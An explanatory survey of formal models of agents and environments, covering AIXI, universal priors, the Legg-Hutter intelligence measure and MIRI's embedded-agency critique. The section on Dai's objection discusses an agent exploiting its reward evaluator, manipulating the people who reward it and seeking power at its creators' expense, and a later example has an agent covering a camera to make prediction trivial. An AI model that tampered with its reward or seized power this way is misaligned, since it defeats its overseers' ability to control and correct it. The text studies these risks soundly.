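# Agents inside their environments: formal models and the problem of a decision procedure that can be run

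## Two interacting systems, and what each side must supply

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, a dog, a chess program or a corporation. Its environment is whatever it acts on. Most formal theories of rational choice treat the two as separate systems joined by one channel that carries actions to the environment and another that carries information back to the agent. Researchers call this the Cartesian or dualistic model, after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

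Real agents fit the model imperfectly. A robot's controller is a chip in the same world as the floor the robot drives on, and its calculations are physical processes that follow the same laws. Such an agent is *embedded* in its environment, and *embedded agency* is the study of how embedded agents could reason and choose well. Most proposals in the field change some part of the separate model, so this section describes that model first.

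### Actions out, percepts back

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn by trial and error, gives a standard version. At each time step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history. A robot's actions, for example, include moving its motors and sending data over a network, and its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

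Two functions describe the whole arrangement. The agent function, also called the policy, takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment function takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible percept. Multiplying the two together step by step yields the probability of any complete history:

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

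Here π is the agent function, ν the environment function, a an action and e a percept. The product contains nothing else, so a physical maze and a perfect simulation of it count as one environment, because they return the same percepts to the same actions. Likewise, two agents that act alike in every possible history count as one agent. Each side is a black box to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* similarly describes a learner that feeds inputs to a sealed computer, reads its outputs, and has to work out which program is inside.

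Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* points out that the separation also prevents any event in the environment from killing the agent or altering its processing, because the environment can only send the agent information in a fixed format. If the agent drops an anvil on its own head, it only receives an observation of the anvil. Leike considers the separate model accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, where nothing in the game can damage or alter the computer.

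### The agent function and the agent program

An agent function is a mathematical object that assigns an action to every sequence of percepts, like a table with one row per sequence. An agent program is code that produces those actions when a machine runs it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig stress this distinction in their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*.

Suppose there are two possible percepts and two possible actions, and the agent gets a percept before each action. After one step it has seen one of 2 possible percept sequences, after two steps one of 4, and after three steps one of 8. A table for three steps therefore has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows. Each row can hold either action, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible agent functions. If the agent acts without randomness, its earlier actions need no extra rows, because the table already fixes them. Over 100 steps the table has 2¹⁰¹ − 2 rows,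 or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

Realistic tables are far larger. *Intelligent Agents* puts the table for chess at 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, compared with fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For a taxi with one camera, driving for an hour, the number of entries has about 250 billion digits. Yet a few lines of code can reproduce a table that grows without limit as the agent's working life gets longer. The chapter's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one.

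However, only a very small share of functions can have short programs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, consider a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so the machine can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. The 100-step example, with only two percepts and two actions, has 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10³⁰ agent functions, so almost none of them has a program that would fit.

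Agents also have limited memory for past percepts. In the textbook chapter *Agents and Environments*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a household agent that buys toilet paper. It orders four dozen rolls when fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90 percent of the average over the last 20 days. A function can be defined over all 20 days of prices, but a program has to store those prices or keep a single running estimate that it adjusts each day. The estimate is simpler to maintain but gives more weight to recent prices, so a program that uses it implements a slightly different function.

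Timing also matters. In Russell and Subramanian's formal treatment, a machine M runs a program l for one time step, outputs any action the program has produced, and goes on to the next percept. If the program is still working, the action is null. They write Agent(l, M) for the resulting function, which depends on M because the same program may return fewer null actions on a faster machine. The functions that some program on M implements form the set Feasible(M), which is much smaller than the set of computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible only if some program on M returns that output when it is due. For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game will find the best move, but it will run out of time under tournament rules.

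Russell and Subramanian define the value of a program in an environment as the value, in that environment, of the function it implements, Agent(l, M). The processor's temperature and the intermediate contents of memory can therefore affect the score only through the actions the agent sends. This is true by construction in a model that separates the agent from its environment.

### Running one side and describing the other

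*REPL's* (scottviteri, 2022), a short post on the type of object an agent is, models the agent and the environment in the same way, each as a pair of functions. One function produces an output from the current internal state, and the other updates that state when the other side's output arrives. A commenter objected that this allows unlimited computation in every time step, which seems unphysical.

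The objection is serious for the agent but much less so for the environment, and this is the central asymmetry of the separate model. The agent has to be run, so an engineer must write a program and a machine must finish each step's work in time for the next. Theorising about the environment requires only a description of which percepts would follow each action, and that description can be definite even when no machine could produce the percepts.

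In an extreme case, the environment's nth observation is 1 if the nth program in a numbered list of all computer programs eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. Every program does one or the other, so the whole sequence is well defined. But no machine can generate it, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

An agent can still do well in this environment. If the reward is one point for repeating the previous observation, a two-line program earns every point after the first step. If the reward is one point for guessing the next observation, guessing by flipping a fair coin earns half a point per step on average. No program can make only finitely many wrong guesses, because correcting them would give a program that decides the halting problem. (A more general proof, relevant to the later question of whether a standard of rational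 choice must be runnable, shows that no runnable agent does well in every environment.) After N steps, an agent that always guesses "halts" has earned one point for each halting program among the first N. That total is well defined, so a theorist may use it as the agent's score, although no program can calculate it for every N.

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens selling sealed boxes that they claim can each answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the claim. An agent with a working box could play the guessing game even if nobody knew how the box worked. There is no reason to expect such a box to exist. Leike notes that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy holds a finite amount of information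 and changes state a finite number of times per second. The thought experiment still distinguishes what an environment does from what anyone can calculate about it.

### When the agent has to simulate the environment

An environment used only to score an agent has to be described but not run. Many agents, however, plan by working out what would probably follow each action and choosing the one with the best prospects. These agents need actual probabilities from the environment function, so they must be able to run, or at least approximate, any environment they simulate. With two actions and two percepts, a plan 20 steps deep has 4²⁰ branches, about a trillion, and each needs a probability.

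Logicians distinguish several degrees to which a program can approximate a function, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines them for functions with numerical values. A function is *computable* if some program always halts with the right value, to whatever accuracy is requested. It is *lower semicomputable* if some program produces estimates that never fall and that approach the true value from below, with no indication of how close they are. It is *limit-computable* if some program's estimates eventually settle on the true value, perhaps after moving up and down, with no signal that they have settled. Leike and Hutter compare this last kind of program to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the true value if the program has run for long enough, but the user can't tell whether it has.

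The halting sequence illustrates all three terms. It is not computable. It is lower semicomputable because we can write down 0 for the nth bit, run program n, and change the 0 to a 1 if the program ever stops. It is also limit-computable, because an estimate that can change only once must settle. Deciding whether a program halts on *every* input is harder, and the answer is not even limit-computable.

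Leike and Hutter, following earlier work, require environments to be lower semicomputable. The halting environment is not, even though its individual bits are. An environment function gives probabilities to whole strings of observations, and this one gives 1 to each true string and 0 to every other. To raise its estimate for a true string to 1, a program would have to confirm the zeros in the string as well as the ones, and no finite run can confirm that a program will never halt.

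### Priors and realizability

An agent that does not know its environment has to plan with several candidate environments at once. Its *prior* is the set of weights it gives them before it has any evidence. As percepts come in, the agent raises the weights of the candidates that predicted them well, lowers the rest, and plans with the weighted average. A much-studied choice is the universal prior, which covers all programs and gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent and the subject of the next section, uses a prior of this kind over all lower semicomputable environments.

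*Realizability* is the condition that the true environment is among the candidates. Economists and game theorists say that a prior meeting this condition has a "grain of truth". Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents, which update a prior in the way just described, typically function well only if the condition holds. They regard it as a weak assumption for a class of candidates as large as AIXI's.

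Under realizability, the true environment has some positive prior weight w, so the weighted average gives any sequence of percepts at least w times the probability that the true environment gives it. For an environment with a 100-bit program, the average can lose at most about 100 bits of predictive accuracy relative to the true environment over the agent's entire life, so its forecasts must become good. Leike proves that under realizability the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy also converges to the real value. This guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent may keep underrating an action it never tries, so realizability alone does not ensure that the agent chooses the best available actions.

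Without realizability, some of this still holds for pure prediction. The weighted average still does worse than each candidate on the list by at most a fixed amount, whatever the true source of the percepts. But if all the candidates are bad, doing almost as well as the best of them is not worth much.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

An agent that has probabilities and rewards still needs a rule for rating actions. *Causal decision theory* rates an action by what it would cause. *Evidential decision theory* rates it by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Suppose an illness makes people nap in the afternoon and later damages their hearts, while naps themselves are harmless. Learning that one is about to nap is then evidence of future heart damage, and evidential decision theory, applied in the simplest way, counts that against napping. Causal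 decision theory does not, because staying awake would not cure the illness.

In the separate model, the two theories recommend the same action. The agent's action depends only on the history and perhaps a private coin toss, so once the history is known, the action gives no further evidence about hidden features of the environment. The probability of a percept *given* an action and its probability if one *makes* the agent take that action therefore both equal ν(e | history, a). The theories can disagree again if part of the environment runs the same program as the agent, because the agent's choice is then evidence about what that part will do.

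### When the environment has to run the agent

Embedding changes what the agent and the environment must each supply. Besides returning percepts, the environment must be powerful enough to compute the agent, so any increase in what the agent can calculate raises what the environment must be able to compute. The agent now needs a description of its world that includes its own computation.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the environment as a computation that simulates the agent in a finite portion of its state, so the environment always has greater capacity than the agent. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains how this limits planning, since the agent has to rely on models that fit inside the environment they model. The difficulty remains even for idealised agents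 with unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers an agent that implements AIXI in a world that may contain another AIXI. Such a world is no longer lower semicomputable, so it lies outside the class of environments that AIXI considers, and the guarantees that rest on realizability no longer apply.

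## The case for keeping agent and environment separate

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. He and later defenders of the theory, such as Cole Wyeth, accept that no real agent stands outside its world, but still think the best place to start is a model that separates the agent from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking that the game is also running the player.

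The case for separation starts from Hutter's argument in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing power would let a machine play perfect chess by brute force, but would not solve driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough. AIXI is his proposed statement of the general problem. If the environment function is known, the best agent is the one with the highest expected total reward. Hutter kept that definition and replaced the unknown environment with a weighted mixture of every environment that a program could generate.

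### The AIXI equation

At step k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each max or Σ ranges over the symbol in parentheses after it, and "arg max" means the action with the highest value. The last sum covers every program q that outputs the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

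Each program q is a candidate environment that reads the agent's actions and writes percepts. It must write the percept for one step before it reads the action for the next. Its weight under the universal prior is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Hutter justifies these weights by Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve more credence. A program's length depends on which universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program, it is written for. Hutter fixes one machine at the outset and treats the choice as a minor detail.

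AIXI learns through the same sum, without a separate learning rule. The past actions and percepts are fixed, so a program that would have written a different percept at any earlier step contributes nothing, and the remaining programs keep their original weights. Random environments need no special treatment. A coin-tossing environment, for instance, appears as a large family of programs that share the same rules but have different outcomes written into them.

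The rewards from the present step up to step m, the *horizon*, come next, followed by the alternating sums and maxima. The agent averages over its percepts because it does not control them, but it does control its actions, so it assumes that it will choose the best one each time. The maximum over aₖ₊₁ is inside the sum over eₖ, so the agent can plan a different next action for each percept it might receive.

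The program q takes the actions as input and does not have to predict them. Suppose a robot sends a thousand irregular commands to its motors. A program that predicted the commands would have to contain them or the process that generated them. The program q only has to specify what each command does, so the commands add nothing to its length. In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth calls the actions a free extra input. He argues that as long as the movements AIXI observes match its record of its own choices, that record explains the movements more simply than any physical account could. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis about where its choices come from.

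Hutter considers the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition of AIXI. A fixed horizon can cause foolish behaviour. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a button that takes away 1 point when pressed, gives 10 points h steps later, and takes away 100 points on the step after that. An AIXI that always looks h steps ahead will keep pressing the button even after it has learned how it works, because the 100-point loss from each press falls one step beyond its horizon.

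An infinite horizon can be just as bad. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent earns nothing while it works, but after √l days of work in a row it can take l days of holiday, each worth one point. If it has 110 days to live, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it lives forever, one more day of work always entitles it to a longer holiday, so it never stops working and never earns a point. Discounting later rewards avoids this, as does a horizon that grows with the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people of age k usually don't plan more than about k years ahead. But there are many ways to discount, and the theory does not single out one as correct.

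### A two-step example

Suppose there are only two candidate environments. Program A is 3 bits long and gives 1 point whenever the action is 0. Program B is 5 bits long and gives 1 point whenever the action is 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling them to sum to 1. The agent acts for two steps.

If AIXI starts with action 0, it expects 0.8 points from the first step and learns from the reward which program it faces. A reward of 1 rules out B, so AIXI plays 0 again. A reward of 0 rules out A, even though A began with four times the weight of B, so AIXI switches to action 1. Either way, it gets 1 point on the second step, for an expected total of 1.8. Starting with action 1 gives an expected total of only 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so AIXI starts with 0.

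| Policy | Points in A (weight 0.8) | Points in B (weight 0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 0, switch after a zero reward | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Start with 1, switch after a zero reward | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

In this example, the best fixed sequence of actions is two zeros, worth 1.6. AIXI gets another 0.2 because it can react to the first reward. Informal summaries sometimes wrongly describe AIXI as choosing the best fixed sequence.

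A small change to the example shows when AIXI explores. Suppose action 0 gives half a point in both environments, while action 1 gives 1 point in B and nothing in A. Only action 1 now reveals which environment AIXI is in. With five steps left, trying action 1 once and then choosing the best action is worth 2.6 points, against 2.5 for always taking action 0. With three steps left, the values are 1.4 and 1.5, so AIXI always takes action 0 and never finds out whether it was in B.

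### The same sum as a score for agents

Instead of looking for the policy that maximises this weighted average, one can use the average to grade any policy. Shane Legg and Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg–Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · V(π, ν)

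Here ν ranges over the computable environments, w(ν) is the environment's weight under the universal prior, and V(π, ν) is π's expected total reward in ν. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the definition needs no horizon or discount rate. Rewards take the place of goals, so specifying the environment is enough to specify the test. For example, an environment that rewards winning at chess tests chess.

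Dividing the points in the example by the maximum of 2 gives the policies in the table scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, as long as the score and the agent use the same weights and treat time the same way. Nobody can calculate the full score exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments and depends on the lengths of their shortest programs. Legg and Veness tried to derive a practical test from the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

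The weights given to different environments are the most contested part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight.

### What AIXI is proved to learn

The strongest results concern prediction, and like the guarantees in the previous section, they cover only the actions the agent takes. Hutter shows that if the true environment is computable, the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite expected sum over the agent's life.

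Hutter uses a simple example to show why no such guarantee is possible for reward. In one environment, starting with action 0 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and starting with action 1 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in may forfeit all reward with its first action, however intelligent it is.

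Even when mistakes are not fatal, acting can be much harder than predicting. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by entering the right 20-bit password. There are 1,048,576 possibilities, so the agent can fail 1,048,575 times before finding it. By contrast, when a 20-bit program generates a sequence of bits, a universal predictor makes a number of errors at most proportional to 20.

Guarantees about reward exist for narrower classes of environments. Hutter proved that if at least one policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, an agent that plans with a weighted mixture of those environments does too. Suitable classes include bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds, and certain environments in which it can always recover from a mistake. AIXI's class does not meet the condition because it contains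 the heaven and hell environments.

### What defenders gain from the boundary

The separation makes "best action" well defined. To compare actions 0 and 1 in the example, the agent supplies each to the same two programs, with the same weights and history. Neither program computes the agent, so supposing that the agent takes either action contradicts neither program. A program that contained the agent would already determine its action, and it would be unclear what to suppose when evaluating the alternative. Soares, who criticises the separate model, grants that AIXI solves the problem it was built for, apart from minor quibbles. He writes that if real agents faced that problem, creating general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI.

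AIXI also gives approximations a fixed target. It is not computable, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score. One such policy copies AIXI's first k moves from a table and then does anything, since discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. The proof shows that the table exists but gives no method for filling it in.

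Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter and Legg, use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They note that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, although brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each further gain. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for a combustion engine. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of universal prediction. This interpretation came after the fact, since they acknowledge that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

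Wyeth also makes a practical argument that some small modification of AIXI will probably be enough. People believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they still discovered neuroscience. The standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect agents built on them to reach general intelligence soon. Pain weakens the human example, because it protects people's bodies whatever they believe about their minds. Wyeth mentions this himself and suggests that evolution patched the problem. AIXI has no such patch built in, and the anvil problem, which a later section covers, is about what could happen without one.

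### Dai's objection: the goals are in the wrong place

Hutter deliberately put rewards in the environment because people will eventually be the environment that the machine communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. In a mailing-list reply to Hutter, *Re: decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) objected that this hides a hard part of the problem. He argued that an agent presumably has real goals besides maximising an abstract number, but in Hutter's model those goals appear only in the part of the environment's program that evaluates the agent and gives the rewards. Unless that part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can find its weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything real, which Dai compared to drug abuse. He wrote that assuming the evaluator is clever enough only moves the problem around.

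Dai wanted the evaluation to be part of the agent. He also wanted goals to refer to the internal state of the environment, because people care about things they will never perceive, such as what happens after they die. He expected this to be very difficult, since there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

Hutter has responded to the worry about exploitation by arguing that any intelligence greater than ours could manipulate the people who reward it, so the problem is not specific to AIXI. He also expects that AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. This second answer seems weak to us as a general defence, because it works only if tampering reduces future rewards. AIXI's equation adds up the rewards received and has no term for what they were supposed to measure, so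 an agent that could permanently secure a high reward signal would have a strong reason to do so.

In the more recent *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) concede much of the objection, writing that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards it was given. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that the designer can choose, which assigns a value to each possible history of actions and percepts. They prove that an optimal policy still exists if this function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference to a history's value.

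The designer may also have to decide what value to assign a history that stops, because some environment programs stop sending percepts. In one example, action 1 always gives 1 point, while action 2 gives 2 points but has a 50 percent chance of ending the interaction before it gives them. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and the weight halves with each later step. If an ended interaction counts as zero reward from then on, always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3. Assigning a different value to ending could make always choosing action 2 the better policy.

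This answers about half of Dai's objection. The goal can now belong to the agent, but it is still defined only over actions and percepts. Two worlds that produce the same history have the same utility, even if, after the agent's last percept, a child it cares about thrives in one and starves in the other. Wyeth also says that choosing a utility function that matches human values is roughly equivalent to all of AI alignment. He thinks AIXI leaves that problem unsolved but separates it from the problem of how to pursue a given goal.

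### Bad universal priors

AIXI is best on average under its own prior, but Hutter originally hoped to show more. His main claim in 2003 was that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". His survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called AIXI "essentially uniquely defined" and listed several senses in which it is optimal. One was Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

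Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this setting, including one that does nothing. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must at some point respond differently to the same history. There is another environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever otherwise, so B does worse there. This environment is computable even if the policies are not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

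Being best on average is a more demanding standard, but it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Suppose a different machine gives B the 3-bit program and A the 5-bit one. Starting with action 1 is then worth 1.8, and the policy that was best before is worth 1.2. In this example the choice of machine affects only the first action, because the first reward reveals whether the environment is A or B. Leike and Hutter constructed priors whose influence can last indefinitely.

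A *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. It adds a "hell" environment, which behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. For example, the hell environment might have a weight of 0.5, with the ordinary mixture scaled down to 0.05. Both predict the same percepts as long as the agent obeys, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the hell environment keeps about 91 percent of the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, deviating is then worth at most about 0.09, so AIXI will obey whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will earn a third of the available reward, although guessing at random would earn half.

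An AIXI built on one machine can have nearly the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score when another machine sets the weights. With the weights from some machines, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest score. Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite lifetime. It pairs every environment with equally weighted copies in which the actions' effects are swapped in every possible way, so all policies have the same expected reward. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

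One response is to look for a "natural" machine that excludes such priors, for example by requiring that it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short translation program. In the dogmatic example above, though, simulating the standard machine takes only about 4 extra bits. The translation in the other direction is longer, but its length depends partly on the complexity of the chosen policy, so dogmas that favor simple policies need shorter translations. Someone must also choose the standard machine.

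Another response is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whatever machine it uses. To do so, it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to sacrifice a great deal of reward. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, since every policy is about equally good once escape is impossible.

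Wyeth thinks the results are natural and not a real obstacle. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so the choice of machine inevitably encodes some knowledge. In pure prediction, experience eventually corrects a poor choice, but an agent that acts may never get that experience because it won't explore when exploring looks too risky. Wyeth considers this reasonable. He adds that people can still correct the agent's misconceptions by giving it suitable histories to learn from.

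This reply works well against the hell environment described above. If a supervisor forces one deviation and the agent then receives any reward above zero, the agent rules out that environment for good. But a prior can also give high weight to an environment that punishes only the hundredth deviation, or the thousandth, and the supervisor would need to know which of these environments the agent's prior favors. Genewein and colleagues now make the narrower claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same universal prior, though other agents can get more reward in some environments.

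## The case for placing the agent inside the world it models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed much of the opposing view. Its researchers mostly accept what Hutter and others have proved about AIXI, but they argue that a physical agent faces a different problem, which better approximations of AIXI may not help solve.

### Naturalized induction

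Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described part of the problem in notes on Facebook, which Rob Bensinger turned into a series of posts. In the first, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Bensinger complains that the leading models of induction, or learning from evidence, do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. *Naturalized induction* would be induction that allows this.

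An agent's hypotheses and its data come in different formats. The hypotheses may concern atoms or quantum fields, while the data are things like "red at this pixel". The agent can't tell from a list of atoms alone which arrangement amounts to its seeing red. Bensinger therefore wants agents to have *bridge hypotheses*, which link physical states, including those of the agent's own hardware, to its experiences. "Experiences" here means data available inside the agent, which need not be conscious. The agent would give each bridge hypothesis a probability and revise it as evidence comes in.

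Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent, Cai, that receives four colours at a time: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY (C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta). Cai believes that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It believes that black normally appears as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta. The puzzle is the second cyan in the third group, which came from the north.

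On Hypothesis A, the northern tile really was black. This requires complicated physical laws: adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile. On Hypothesis B, the northern tile was grey, and Cai sees northern grey tiles as black. This requires only the first of these laws. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they lead to different predictions.

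Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and Hypothesis B the simpler physics, so an agent needs a way to weigh one kind of simplicity against the other. If complicated bridges carried no penalty, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some complex experience. If it accepts only very simple bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states. Bensinger does not give a formula for the right balance. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), he calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" and worries that permanently separating them from physical hypotheses could lead to the wrong penalties for complexity.

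Cai also needs hypotheses about its own hardware. A single black tile is too simple to do Cai's reasoning, so the reasoning must happen somewhere else or in finer detail than Cai's model shows. An AI that looked at its own chip under a microscope might find transistors with positive and negative voltages, but it would still have to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its memory. Its designers could build in a fixed answer, but they cannot be certain of every step from physics to perception, and the answer might change if the hardware changes.

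In *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger argues that agents built on the separate model have just one fixed bridge, in which the agent perceives whatever the environment writes. AIXI could represent both theories about Cai's tiles, since a program can simulate the grid and translate it into colours. But none of AIXI's hypotheses allow for a hardware change that would alter how it reasons.

V_V, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, doubted that this distinction is fundamental. V_V argued that people start out as intuitive dualists and revise that view, so a sufficiently smart agent should also learn a model of itself if it needs one. Bensinger had already conceded there that some crude fix might make the flaw harmless, but he was not confident of finding one, because an agent needs to know far more about the physical basis of its thinking than which events would destroy it. V_V is right that one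 of AIXI's environment programs could include a detailed simulation of AIXI's hardware, but that program would still receive the actions as input. It could represent damage to the hardware as strange percepts or as actions that stop having effects, but not as a change in how the agent chooses.

The most developed formal proposal is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy explains in an interview with Daniel Filan (2022).

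### Soares's three questions

Soares wanted a statement of the embedded problem as exact as the statements that Ray Solomonoff and Hutter gave of theirs. In Solomonoff's problem, from 1964, an environment is any Turing machine that writes out a sequence of bits, and the agent gives a probability for each next bit. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, it loses about 0.15 points if that probability was 0.9 and about 3.3 points if it was 0.1. The overall score of an agent A is

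SI(A) = Σ(M) 2^(−⟨M⟩) · S(A, M)

where M ranges over the environments, ⟨M⟩ is the length of M's program in bits, and S(A, M) is A's score in M. Anyone who writes such a definition has to choose a set of environments, a way to score the agent in each one, and a distribution that weights them. Hutter's main change was to the scoring, where he replaced accurate prediction with total reward. Soares asks what the choices should be when the environment computes the agent.

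Almost no Turing machines contain any given algorithm, so it would be strange to test the algorithm in all of them. Testing it only in environments that embed it would require a definition of "embed", and nobody has a satisfactory one. A computer that runs the algorithm's code presumably embeds it, but it is less clear whether a machine does if it runs different code with the same outputs or looks up the outputs in a table. The set of test environments must also include the real universe. Soares notes that the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but scientists once thought the world was Newtonian. An agent that is supposed to surpass its programmers' knowledge should not depend on their having the right physics.

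An agent that can act on its surroundings can also make them easier to predict, which complicates how to score its success. If the score depends on predicting a camera's output, the agent could cover the lens and predict darkness perfectly. Soares asks whether the agent deserves credit for that, and whether it deserves credit for building a new sensor. The environment can also alter the agent's internals, and the boundary between the two can move. How the agent reaches its decision may matter too. In one of Soares's examples, an agent loses its prize if its computations generate too much heat.

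Like Dai, Soares wants goals to concern the world and not just the agent's percepts. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, which he defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To score the agent, someone has to find the carbon atoms in a Turing machine that may simulate quantum mechanics, or some physics that nobody has thought of yet. He calls this the ontology identification problem.

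The right distribution over worlds should favour simple ones, but simplicity is hard to define when the set of possible realities is unknown. The agent's presence complicates the choice further. Two worlds might have equally short programs, though one contains a single copy of the agent and the other a million. Weighting by program length treats these worlds equally, but an agent that treats its own existence as evidence might favour the world with a million copies. Soares expects a good formalization to clarify how much an agent should infer from its own existence.

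He thinks the answers would be "almost certainly uncomputable" but still useful for evaluating practical programs. Putting a time limit on Solomonoff's method is not enough, because the limited agent takes longer to run than any world it can consider.

An earlier paper, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify. Soares found that it shed little light on his questions, because someone must first supply a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment. In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant add that the measure relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside the universe, where an embedded agent cannot go.

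### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, explains the wider problem through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, and Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person doing the same. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which one it is, but he knows exactly how each would respond to any sequence of button presses. He never has to think about himself, whereas Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

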